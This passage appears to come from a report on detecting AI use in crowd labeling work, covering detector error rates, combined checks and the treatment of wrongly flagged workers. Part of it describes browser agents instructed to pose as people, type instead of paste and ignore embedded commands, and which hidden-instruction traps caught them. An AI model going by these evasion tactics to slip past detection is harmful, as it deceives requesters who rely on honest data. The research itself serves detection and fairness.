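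Preferences leave people more room to differ than classification rules do, so these results may not carry over fully to comparisons of chatbot answers. J-Detector's results on HelpSteer3 do suggest that people and the models of 2025 still judged such answers somewhat differently. But those differences are averages, and individual workers vary. Someone who sincerely prefers long, detailed, well-formatted answers will make choices that J-Detector associates with models. Collecting more labels from this person would only make the requester more confident in a false flag, because each choice adds a little more to the same total.

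A requester's instructions can also make honest workers' labels more similar to a model's. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the coders. Rules this clear improve the labels, but they also make it harder to tell honest workers from those who copy a model.

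## What does a flag prove, and does combining checks help?

A check can flag both a worker who copies a model's labels and an honest worker who shares the model's preferences. The chance that a flag is correct depends on the check's error rates and, just as much, on how common AI use is among the people it screens. Adding a second check can help a lot, but only if it tends to be wrong about different people than the first.

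### The same check on two platforms

Imagine a check that catches 80% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A requester runs it on 1,000 submissions, of which 80 are AI-assisted, close to the 8% that Xu and Malkin suspected on Prolific. The check flags 64 of those 80 and 46 of the 920 honest submissions, so its precision is 64 out of 110, or 58%. If 840 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted, close to the 83.7% they suspected on Mechanical Turk, the check flags 672 of them and only 8 honest submissions. Its precision is then 99%. The general formula is:

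precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A flag from this check has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%). If the base rate of AI use is 8%, a flag raises the odds of AI use from 8:92 to 128:92. If the base rate is below about 6%, most flags are wrong.

The problem remains even with better error rates. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-generated essays and 95% of human ones. If half of the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are, just 16% of its flags are correct.

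The check provides equally strong evidence on both platforms. Much of the 99% reflects how other people on the second platform behave, since 84% of all submissions there are AI-assisted. Submissions that pass the check are also more likely to be AI-assisted there, at 168 of 320, compared with 16 of 890 on the first platform.

Some detectors print a figure such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that this may not be a probability but a rescaled score, or an estimate of how much of the text resembles AI writing. Even if it is a probability, it holds only for the mixture of texts that the developers used to calibrate it. If half of those texts were AI-generated, a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that the text is AI-generated. On a platform where 8% of submissions are AI-assisted, the same evidence gives a probability of about 81%.

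### Estimating how many people used AI without knowing who

Requesters usually don't know the base rate, but they can estimate it from the flags. The flagged share consists of correct flags (sensitivity × base rate) and false ones (false positive rate × the honest share). Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first example, 11% of submissions have a flag, and (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) gives 8%, the true figure. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 submissions. With 100, it is about 8 points, so the requester could hardly distinguish a little AI use from none.

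This estimate can be accurate even though 42% of the flags are wrong, because the requester knows roughly how many false flags to subtract and doesn't need to know which ones they are. The estimate is enough to decide whether the data is usable, or to test whether asking workers not to use AI made a difference. But it can't be used to determine whether a particular flagged worker is one of the 64 flagged correctly or the 46 flagged falsely.

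The correction also works only if the error rates hold for these workers and this task. If the real false positive rate is 11% instead of 5%, the same 110 flags could come from 1,000 honest submissions.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran into this problem when they estimated how many web pages contain AI text. They set the threshold of an open detector from Pangram so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when AI text was very rare, the detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. If they had corrected the bilingual figure using a 1% false positive rate and the 72.5% sensitivity they measured on English text, they would have estimated that about 38% of those pages contained AI text.

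The researchers checked that these flags were mistakes by running Pangram's commercial detector on a sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 the open detector had flagged. They then used the old pages to estimate separate false positive rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of website. A requester with no old submissions for the same task could use a supervised sample of the same workers instead.

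Errors in a detector's estimated sensitivity also distort estimates of how common AI use is. The open detector caught 89.9% of AI texts when the test included material related to its training data, but 72.5% when Visokay and colleagues left that material out. Using the higher figure would have made AI use look about a fifth less common than it was. Requesters who rely on a vendor's own tests may overestimate sensitivity in the same way.

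In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the correction moved the estimate only from 33.3% to 35.4% because the classifier had made few errors in testing. The correction is much less stable for weak detectors. On texts of 50 tokens, for example, Binoculars caught 22% of AI texts and flagged 5% of human ones. At those rates, every percentage point of error in the flagged share moves the corrected estimate by almost six percentage points.

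Sometimes the estimated base rate is impossible. With the error rates of the illustrative check, a flagged share of 3% gives a base rate of about −3%, and a flagged share of 83.7% gives 105%. In a small sample this may be chance, but in a large one at least one of the error rates is wrong.

### One hundred chances to be flagged

Labelers often submit hundreds of answers, and each one is another opportunity for a false flag. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest worker's chance of getting through 100 checks without a flag is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. About 63% of honest workers would get at least one false flag.

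*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* gives real figures for this build-up among applicants who each wrote at least five essays before ChatGPT's release. With both "AI" and "Mixed" verdicts counted as flags, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020, and 6.4% of the applicants had at least one essay flagged. If errors were independent across five essays, 6.8% would have. Pangram flagged 2.8% of the essays from 2022, and 11.9% of the applicants had at least one flagged, compared with 13.2% if errors were independent. The errors were therefore spread fairly evenly, with only a slight tendency to fall on the same people.

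Errors are probably more concentrated in labeling work than in the admissions essays, which covered different topics. A labeler may write the same kind of justification all day, perhaps with the same opening and structure each time. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. It could react to a worker's standard phrasing in a similar way. Other habits, such as drafting every answer in a word processor, can trigger a check even more consistently.

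The same average error rate can therefore affect workers very differently. If 1,000 honest workers submit 100 answers each, a 1% false positive rate produces about 1,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, those flags fall on about 634 people, and only three or four people get five or more. But the rate is also 1% if the check flags every answer from ten workers and none from anyone else.

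A requester might reasonably ignore single flags and investigate anyone with five or more. This rule works very well if the check's errors are independent. If the check had 80% sensitivity, a worker who used AI for ten of the 100 answers would get about nine flags, and very few honest workers would reach five. But if the check is always wrong about the same ten honest people, the requester would investigate exactly those ten and see 100 flags against each of them, all from the same repeated error.

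### Any check or several?

A requester who uses more than one check has to decide how many a worker must fail before being flagged. The table assumes that each check has the same rates as the illustrative one (80% and 5%), that the base rate is 8%, and that the checks' errors are independent.

| Rule | AI-assisted flagged (of 80) | Honest flagged (of 920) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 64 | 46 | 58% |
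| Either of two checks | 77 | 90 | 46% |
| Both of two checks | 51 | 2 | 96% |
| At least two of three checks | 72 | 7 | 91% |

Flagging anyone who fails either check finds more AI use but almost doubles the number of false flags, and each added check increases that number further. If a survey had 16 checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 15% of honest people would fail at least one.

Requiring two failures out of three is better than a single check in every respect only if the checks are independent. If half of the honest workers who fail the first check also fail the second, flagging those who fail both produces 23 false flags instead of the two expected under independence, and precision falls from 96% to 69%.

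How much errors overlap depends on what the checks measure. In the 2023 test on TOEFL essays, which Schnell recounts, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. With their average false positive rate of 61.3%, independent errors would have produced at most three such essays. The detectors all tended to misclassify predictable English, so a requester who treated seven matching flags as independent evidence would have been most certain of AI use by some of the people with the plainest English.

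Visokay and colleagues found no such overlap between Pangram's open detector and Binoculars, which work in different ways. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English-language pages (including bilingual ones) from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. However, they tended to miss the same AI texts. On one test collection, each missed about 28%, and the correlation between their misses implies that both missed about 13%, compared with the 8% expected from independent errors.

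The open and commercial versions of Pangram overlapped more. The commercial version missed 36% of the AI texts that the open one had missed, but only 4% of those the open one had caught. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial version out of their estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. For a requester trying to find more AI users, it would therefore add less than an unrelated detector of the same quality. It could still help clear honest people, since it flagged none of the 1,593 human-written texts in the sample that the open version had wrongly flagged.

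Running more classifiers on a text can't extract information that the text doesn't contain. Schnell shows that with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between the two distributions. If the distributions overlap by 40%, even an ideal detector misclassifies 20% of the texts on average. Short justifications probably overlap a lot, because a person and a model may both write that the first reply follows the instructions more closely. A paste log adds a different kind of information, about how the answer was entered.

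Different kinds of checks can flag a worker for the same innocent reason. A worker who uses a translation program may leave the tab, paste in text, and translate and follow an instruction intended only for a model. Three checks would then flag the worker because of one program. Asking the worker about translation tools would do more to resolve the case than running a fourth check.

Passing a check is evidence that a worker didn't use AI, but requesters can easily overlook it. If a worker fails one of two independent checks with these error rates, passing the other lowers the chance that they used AI from 58% to 23%. The pass lowers it this much because the check catches most AI use. Passing a check that catches only a fifth of AI users would barely change the odds.

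Counting failures also treats every check as equally strong, but a match with two randomly drawn hidden phrases is far stronger evidence than frequent tab switching. A rule that requires two failures would not flag a worker whose submission matched both phrases if that worker had switched off the paste log, yet it would flag someone who left the page often and finished quickly. Multiplying the odds by each check's likelihood ratio makes more sense, as long as the checks' errors are independent and the requester has measured those ratios on similar workers.

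### Why a combined check can catch almost nobody

Requiring a submission to fail several checks works badly if the checks detect different ways of using AI. In 2025, Rilla and colleagues described a study on Prolific that used several checks. They added the checks after a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. In the main study, the page blocked copying and pasting but recorded the attempts.

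| Check | Participants who failed |
|---|---|
| Followed an instruction in white text | 1.6% |
| Tried to copy or paste | 4.7% |
| Scored below 0.7 on reCAPTCHA v3 | 2.7% |
| Could not get past reCAPTCHA v2 | 0.2% |

reCAPTCHA is a Google service for detecting automated visitors. Version 2 asks people to tick a box and sometimes solve a small puzzle, while version 3 gives each visitor a score from 0 (probably automated) to 1 (probably human).

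The white text caught 16 people, only two of whom also had a low reCAPTCHA v3 score. The percentages imply about 1,000 participants, so roughly 27 people had low scores. Flagging anyone who failed either check would catch about 41 people, while flagging only those who failed both would catch two.

The other 14 may also have used AI. Someone who copies a question into ChatGPT by hand is a human visitor and may behave like one on the page, so a good reCAPTCHA score is no evidence that they wrote the answer. The score is more relevant to browser agents. Without ground truth, nobody can tell how many of the people who failed any of these checks had used AI.

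Rilla and colleagues presented the study as an illustration, not as a new empirical finding. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), the version published by *Nature Communications*, keeps the pilot figure in the main text and gives details in a supplement. In both versions, they recommend layers of checks and argue that different kinds of AI use need different measures. This fits the small overlap, but people may then be flagged for failing only one layer, so false positives add up.

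Workers' admissions also overlap little with other signs. In the prevention experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 31 workers showed strong signs of using a model, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted it without showing those signs. Accepting either kind of evidence gives 62 workers, while requiring both leaves 11.

### Checks designed for people who copy and paste

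Browser agents make it harder to choose a combination of checks in advance. For a paper from September 2026, Rilla and colleagues gave nine agents a survey about attitudes to AI and had each complete it 40 times in January and February. They told the agents to pose as people of particular ages and genders, to type instead of pasting, and to ignore embedded commands.

Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. These three divided the agents most clearly:

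| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 score of 0.5 or below | Attempted to paste | Followed a hidden instruction in a tiny box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models using a free browser extension | 8–30% of runs | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o using the same extension | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Perplexity Comet | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT Agent | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Browser Use and Manus | 100% | 0% | 0% |

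Flagging any run that failed at least one of these three checks would have caught all 360 runs. Requiring two failures would have caught only 43, or 12%. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the three checks were chosen after seeing which agents failed them. A new agent could pass all three, and tests on agents can't show how many honest people the combination would flag.

Rilla and colleagues found that free-text answers separated agents from people better than anything else they measured. They converted each answer into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the average agent answer and the average answer from 3,242 people on Prolific. The median distance was 21.1 for agents built entirely from open software, 16.9 for those that combined a commercial model with the free extension, and 16.0 for fully commercial agents. The agents' completion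 times and ratings were much closer to people's.

Part of that contrast arises because the measure combines the differences across all 1,024 numbers for a text, while a rating or a completion time is a single number. A difference of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.5 for a rating, but 16 for a text if every number differs by that much. Free text may still be the best separator, but these distances don't show by how much. They also describe averages, so a requester can't derive from them a sensitivity or false positive rate for one person's answer.

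Cost may not deter people from using agents. Apart from the hardware, the open models cost only electricity to run, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The human participants received £0.75. Rilla and colleagues note that estimates of agent use are still low on most platforms, but argue that these prices make current estimates a poor guide to future use.

Xu and Malkin saw similar differences in 270 trials with three commercial agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers and got stuck when the page blocked pasting. Claude's agent produced no paste or keyboard events and finished 18 of 30 attempts on the same page. Gemini's agent refused to take the survey in all 90 of its trials.

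Whether a paste log flags an agent therefore depends mainly on how the agent's software enters text. Xu and Malkin warn that their copy-and-paste rules may become obsolete because of agents. The requester might not notice, because a worker who switches from a chatbot tab to an agent may stop triggering the rules.

The correction for estimating AI use would then make AI use look lower than it is. Suppose 8% of submissions remain AI-assisted, but half of the AI users switch to agents that the illustrative check never catches. The check's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, and the flagged share drops from 11% to 7.8%. A requester who still assumes 80% sensitivity would estimate that only 3.7% of submissions are AI-assisted, and conclude that AI use had fallen by more than half when it hadn't changed.

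## What happens to honest workers who are flagged?

An honest worker who is wrongly flagged can lose the pay for a five-minute survey or a job they live on. The outcome depends more on what the requester and the platform do next, and on whether anyone asks the worker for an explanation, than on the check itself.

### What researchers did about suspected AI use

Velutharambath and colleagues asked the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use how they responded. The researchers could give several answers.

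| Response | Researchers | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded the data | 25 | 56.8% |
| Kept the data with a label | 12 | 27.3% |
| Set the data aside for separate analysis | 11 | 25.0% |
| Kept the data without special treatment | 6 | 13.6% |
| Rejected the submission | 17 | 38.6% |
| Blocked the worker | 17 | 38.6% |
| Reported the worker on the platform | 7 | 15.9% |
| Withheld payment | 7 | 15.9% |
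| Confronted the worker | 7 | 15.9% |
| Took no action against the worker | 13 | 29.5% |

Rejecting a submission on Prolific means not paying for it, so more than seven researchers probably left someone unpaid. At most seven of the 31 researchers who took action against a worker confronted one, so the others may never have heard the worker's side.

Most of the 44 had judged by writing style or speed, and nobody knows how many of the people they rejected or blocked were honest. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that such penalties are based on unreliable signals and that researchers lose valid data along with the bad.

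### From a flag to a closed account on Prolific

Under Prolific's public guide for researchers, *What to do with flagged responses*, researchers should not reject a submission on suspicion alone. Rejection withholds the worker's pay and damages their record. Researchers can instead exclude the submission from their analysis while still paying the worker and leaving the record unaffected.

| Event | Effect on the worker | Who can reverse it |
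|---|---|---|
| A flag | A warning, but no permanent mark | The researcher can approve the work anyway |
| Repeated flags | Possibly a temporary ban from all studies | Nobody; the worker waits for a timer to run out |
| A rejection | No pay and a mark on the record | The researcher, or Prolific after a dispute |
| Too many rejections | No further studies | Prolific, if it overturns enough of them |

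The temporary ban is the harshest part of this system for an honest worker. Prolific tells participants that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review and "not a decision", yet repeated flags can stop someone from working before any researcher has made a decision. Support staff can't lift or shorten the ban. Prolific promises a "deep manual review" by a person before it puts an account on hold over flags, but it makes no such promise about temporary bans.

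The guide tells researchers to confirm a "Low" rating, the worst one, with a brief manual review and then reject the submission. It's unclear how this review could confirm the rating, because researchers mostly see only the answers and which questions were flagged, not how the worker entered the text.

A worker who wants to contest a rejection first writes to the researcher. Prolific advises allowing seven days for a reply before contacting support. If support upholds the rejection, the decision is final unless the worker produces new evidence, which is hard for someone who has never seen the log. Prolific may not notify the worker separately of the result. To limit the damage, the platform by default caps the number of submissions a researcher can reject in each study, according to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission*.

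Prolific also tells workers that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions. At that rate, someone who honestly completes 200 checked studies should expect about one false flag. The true rate may be higher. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* reports a sensitivity of 78.9%, which most of the company's descriptions leave out, and an overall accuracy of 88.4%, both for the LLM and bot checks combined. If these figures and the 98.7% precision all come from one set of test submissions, about 52% of that set was AI-assisted, and the checks wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the honest submissions, almost twice the advertised rate. The 0.6% would then be close to the number of false flags divided by all the test submissions, including the AI-assisted ones.

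None of these pages gives the number of workers who dispute a rejection, or the share who win.

### How other platforms handle rejections

CloudResearch's Connect platform lets researchers reject work on weaker grounds than Prolific, which asks for clear evidence of a violation. According to CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?*, researchers may reject work if they believe the participant didn't make a good-faith effort or failed to follow the instructions. On Connect, too, a rejection lowers the worker's quality score. The company mainly advises workers to message the researcher, who can reverse the decision or sometimes allow another attempt.

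Some Mechanical Turk workers dispute rejections through TurkerView, an outside website that builds a case report and a message to the requester, along with a one-minute video explaining how to overturn a rejection. This makes it easier for requesters to correct a mistake, but gives workers no way to pressure a requester who refuses.

Employers of AI trainers can remove people faster. Mercor told Cox that it takes experts off a project as soon as it confirms AI use. A worker whose survey answer is rejected loses that payment and some reputation, whereas a contractor removed from a long project also loses all the later hours of work.

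### Allegations and documented cases

Workers have often complained about labeling companies, but there is little good evidence of labelers losing work over false AI flags. Cox saw one contractor's termination letter, but that contractor admitted using AI.

Most public complaints concern reasons other than suspected AI use, or no stated reason. *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, a petition on Coworker.org, alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of contractors' accounts without explanation or appeal and kept their earnings. If the company gave no explanation, outsiders can't tell whether AI flags led to any of the closures. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* describes Mechanical Turk workers who couldn't access money they had already earned.

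Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* covers five contractors whose accounts Handshake AI suspended without warning. The company cited discrepancies in credentials, work done outside the US, and tasks that took longer than its benchmarks. Reviewers on OpenAI projects also treat very fast work as a sign of AI, so honest workers can get into trouble for being too slow or too fast. A contractor called Victoria told bianet, a Turkish news outlet, that the client on their project cut the time for each task and withheld pay from anyone who ran over, and that colleagues on Slack worried one badly rated task would get them removed.

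Lawsuits have not resolved the question either. In a class action, former Outlier worker Steve McKinney alleges that Scale AI, which owns Outlier, promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). In April 2026, according to bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. The settlement is not a court finding, and none of those claims was about false AI flags.

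The clearest case involves a freelance writer rather than a labeler. Mark told Gizmodo that a client of three years said a detector had scored one article as 95% likely to be AI-generated. Mark sent the client the Google Doc with its timestamped drafting history, but it didn't help, and losing the work cost Mark 90% of their income. The account is Mark's own. Most labelers couldn't offer evidence as good as a drafting history, since they usually type into a box on someone else's page.

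Labelers often have little money to fall back on. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Even a temporary ban could cause people in that position to miss a bill.

### Should the worker see the evidence?

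Reviewers on OpenAI projects are told not to say why they suspect someone. Prolific also withholds information, but less strictly. Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, writes that the company shares what it can without revealing the signals that keep the system secure.

The case for keeping detection methods secret is strong. An explanation to one contractor can reach thousands of others through a Slack channel within the hour, and many signs of AI use are easy to remove once people know them. Successful evasion also hurts honest workers, because requesters who can't trust a platform's data will take their projects elsewhere. And a platform that weighs many signals, as Prolific says it does with more than 50, can avoid penalizing someone over a single misleading one without publishing the list. Banks gives the example of a VPN, which hides a computer's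 address. The system notes it but won't ban anyone for that alone.

Workers can't answer an accusation without knowing the evidence behind it. A worker told only "we believe you used AI" can do little except deny it, which a dishonest worker would do too. But if the accusation is "your third answer appeared without any key presses", a worker who dictated that answer can say so and demonstrate the software. Secrecy also lets bad evidence go unchallenged. For example, a reviewer who dislikes em dashes could end someone's contract for using them and never have to defend that reason.

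Much of this dispute is about how much a particular explanation would reveal beyond what people already know. Prolific says publicly that its check looks for copying, pasting and tab switching, so telling a worker which answer they seem to have pasted would reveal very little. But if a platform shared a reviewer's list of suspicious phrases, workers could avoid them. A platform could therefore tell a worker which answer was flagged and what kind of evidence it relied on, keep its thresholds and word lists private, and let someone other than the original reviewer examine the full record.

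### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers paste logs and screenshots whenever they relate to an identifiable person. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If a company is allowed to make such a decision because of a contract or the worker's consent, the worker can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Closing an account that a worker depends on for income would probably count as a significant effect, but refusing a single small payment might not. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if it involves genuine human review, though approving every flag without reading it probably wouldn't qualify.

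WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises requesters who log typing to record only how people enter text, never sensitive content, and to check that any methods based on IP addresses comply with EU rules.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes much further than Article 22. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing payment with the support of an automated system, by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

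Prolific's temporary bans would be hard to reconcile with these rules if they follow automatically from repeated flags, because no person would have made the decision. Where the right to written reasons applies, a company also couldn't keep refusing to tell a contractor why it suspected AI use. The directive still allows some secrecy, since courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence and take measures to protect it.

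Platforms may not use automated systems to process private conversations or to collect data while someone isn't working or offering to work, which makes random desktop screenshots risky. They also may not infer a disability from personal data. To avoid falsely flagging disabled typists, a platform would therefore have to ask them about their tools rather than have software infer a disability from their typing.

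### Does the directive reach labelers?

The EU Platform Work Directive probably covers most labelers who work inside the EU. Its definition of a platform includes online work and requires some automated monitoring or decision-making. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, an analysis based on interviews with employment lawyers, predicts that the definition will cover businesses not usually called platforms. The rules on automated management also protect self-employed people, and they apply wherever the company is based, so a labeler in Milan who works for a San Francisco firm would be covered. Because the work must be done in the EU, a labeler in Nairobi would not be covered even if the firm were in Milan.

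Even inside the EU, the right to reasons has gaps, because it covers only decisions that an automated system makes or supports. If a reviewer follows OpenAI's ban on detection tools and judges by reading alone, the verdict could fall outside that right. The contractor would have a better argument that the right applies if software also measured how fast they worked. On Prolific, the researcher rejects the work, not the platform, so a court might have to decide whose decision it was. It might also have to decide whether answering a survey counts as work.

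The immediate problem is that most countries have not adopted the directive into national law, which they had to do by December 2, 2026. Until a country does, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

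Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a different directive. But employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of this directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting to see if it will.

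### The US, Kenya and the new international convention

The US has no comparable federal law, so American labelers mostly depend on their contracts. Their lawsuits focus on whether they are employees. *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson, the law firm that brought class actions against Scale AI and Surge AI, explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, partly by showing that it doesn't control how the person works. Detailed rules and constant monitoring could help a worker argue that the company has that control. A worker who won would get minimum wages and overtime, but no general right to see the evidence behind an AI flag.

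AFP reports that Kenya, like many other countries, has no law on data annotation. At the time of the report, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members and was preparing a code of conduct for the large platforms. A code can put pressure on a company but can't force it to reopen a worker's account.

Convention 193, on work in the platform economy, may eventually give these workers more protection. The International Labour Organization adopted it in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) explains that the convention lets workers request a written explanation and a review, "with appropriate human involvement", of automated decisions such as nonpayment or deactivation. It binds only the countries that ratify it. The vote was 406 to 8 with 38 abstentions, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, but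 several governments that matter for labeling did not support it. The US voted against the convention, and India and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Bot Populi.

### Workers who change how they write, or give up

Honest workers who fear being flagged have a reason to write worse. They may leave typos in, avoid dashes, or replace a precise word with a vaguer one because a reviewer might think a chatbot chose it. We don't know how many labelers do this. If they do it when their text is used as training data, the requester is paying for deliberately clumsy examples.

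Second-language writers face a harder choice because some detectors are more likely to flag their unaided English. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific in which the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. A strict ban therefore affects people who can make a judgment but struggle to put it into words. A requester who wants only the rating could let them write the justification in their own language.

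Disabled workers can fail a check because of the equipment they use. Prolific acknowledges in its guide that accessibility tools may cause a "Mixed" result on the bot check, and its *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* tells researchers not to run that check if their study requires such tools. Most studies don't require them, so this rule doesn't protect a blind person who uses a screen reader in an ordinary study unless the researcher happens to ask.

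### Honest labels that disappear from the data

*The Problems with Proxies (2024)* examines the proxies that requesters use to select good data and filter out supposed bad actors. It argues that requesters notice workers mainly when blaming them for corrupting a dataset. An AI flag is another such proxy, and filtering on it can remove certain opinions more often than others.

Suppose 900 honest workers and 100 who copy a chatbot compare a long reply with a short one. Of the honest workers, 60% prefer the long reply, and the chatbot prefers it too. With no check, 64% of the labels favor the long reply. A check then catches 80 of the copiers, but also wrongly flags 10% of the honest workers who chose the long reply and 2% of those who chose the short one. Removing the flagged workers' labels lowers the share favoring the long reply to 59%, which is closer to the honest workers' 60%. If none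 of the workers had used AI, the same check would have lowered the share from an accurate 60% to 58%.

A biased check can improve a dataset when many people cheat and damage it when few do. It wrongly flags 61 honest workers in the group with copiers and 68 in the group without any. The requester may have a good reason to drop these workers' labels, but that doesn't justify withholding their pay.

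### Fairer procedures

Prolific's guide recommends deciding what counts as a suspicious answer before collecting any data, applying the rule to everyone, and recording the reason for each exclusion. It also recommends running the analysis with and without the suspicious answers and publishing both results. Velutharambath and colleagues give similar advice. These steps make it harder for researchers to drop inconvenient answers by calling them AI-generated, though they protect the research more directly than the workers.

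Paying for excluded work protects workers better and is often cheap. The check in the earlier base-rate example flagged 110 of 1,000 submissions, 46 of them honest. A requester who paid for all 110 would spend 11% of the budget on unused labels. That is a small sum for a short survey but a considerable one when experts charge by the hour.

The main objection is that a ban without penalties may not deter anyone. There is little evidence on this. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants and suspected nobody of using AI in a Prolific group they had asked not to use it, but that group had only 50 people. Neither their study nor the larger prevention experiment on Prolific compared a polite request with a threat to withhold pay, so the added effect of the threat is unknown.

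Requesters can also make it safe to admit AI use. The researchers in the Stanford survey promised participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their eligibility for later studies, and about a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions at least sometimes. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest asking workers which tool they used and for what. Their suggestion is meant for tasks that allow some AI help, but a requester who bans it could ask the same questions and exclude AI-assisted answers without penalizing the worker.

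On long contracts, excluding flagged work doesn't settle whether the worker keeps the job, so the platform could say in advance what evidence it will accept, such as a drafting history or a short supervised task. A supervised task would show whether the worker can produce work of that quality alone, but not whether they produced the flagged work alone.

Almost every platform that defends its procedure cites human review, but a reviewer who trusts the software will approve its mistakes. A platform can measure this by taking work that people did under supervision, attaching invented flags, and mixing it into the reviewers' ordinary queue. If the reviewers uphold most of those flags, their review isn't protecting honest workers.
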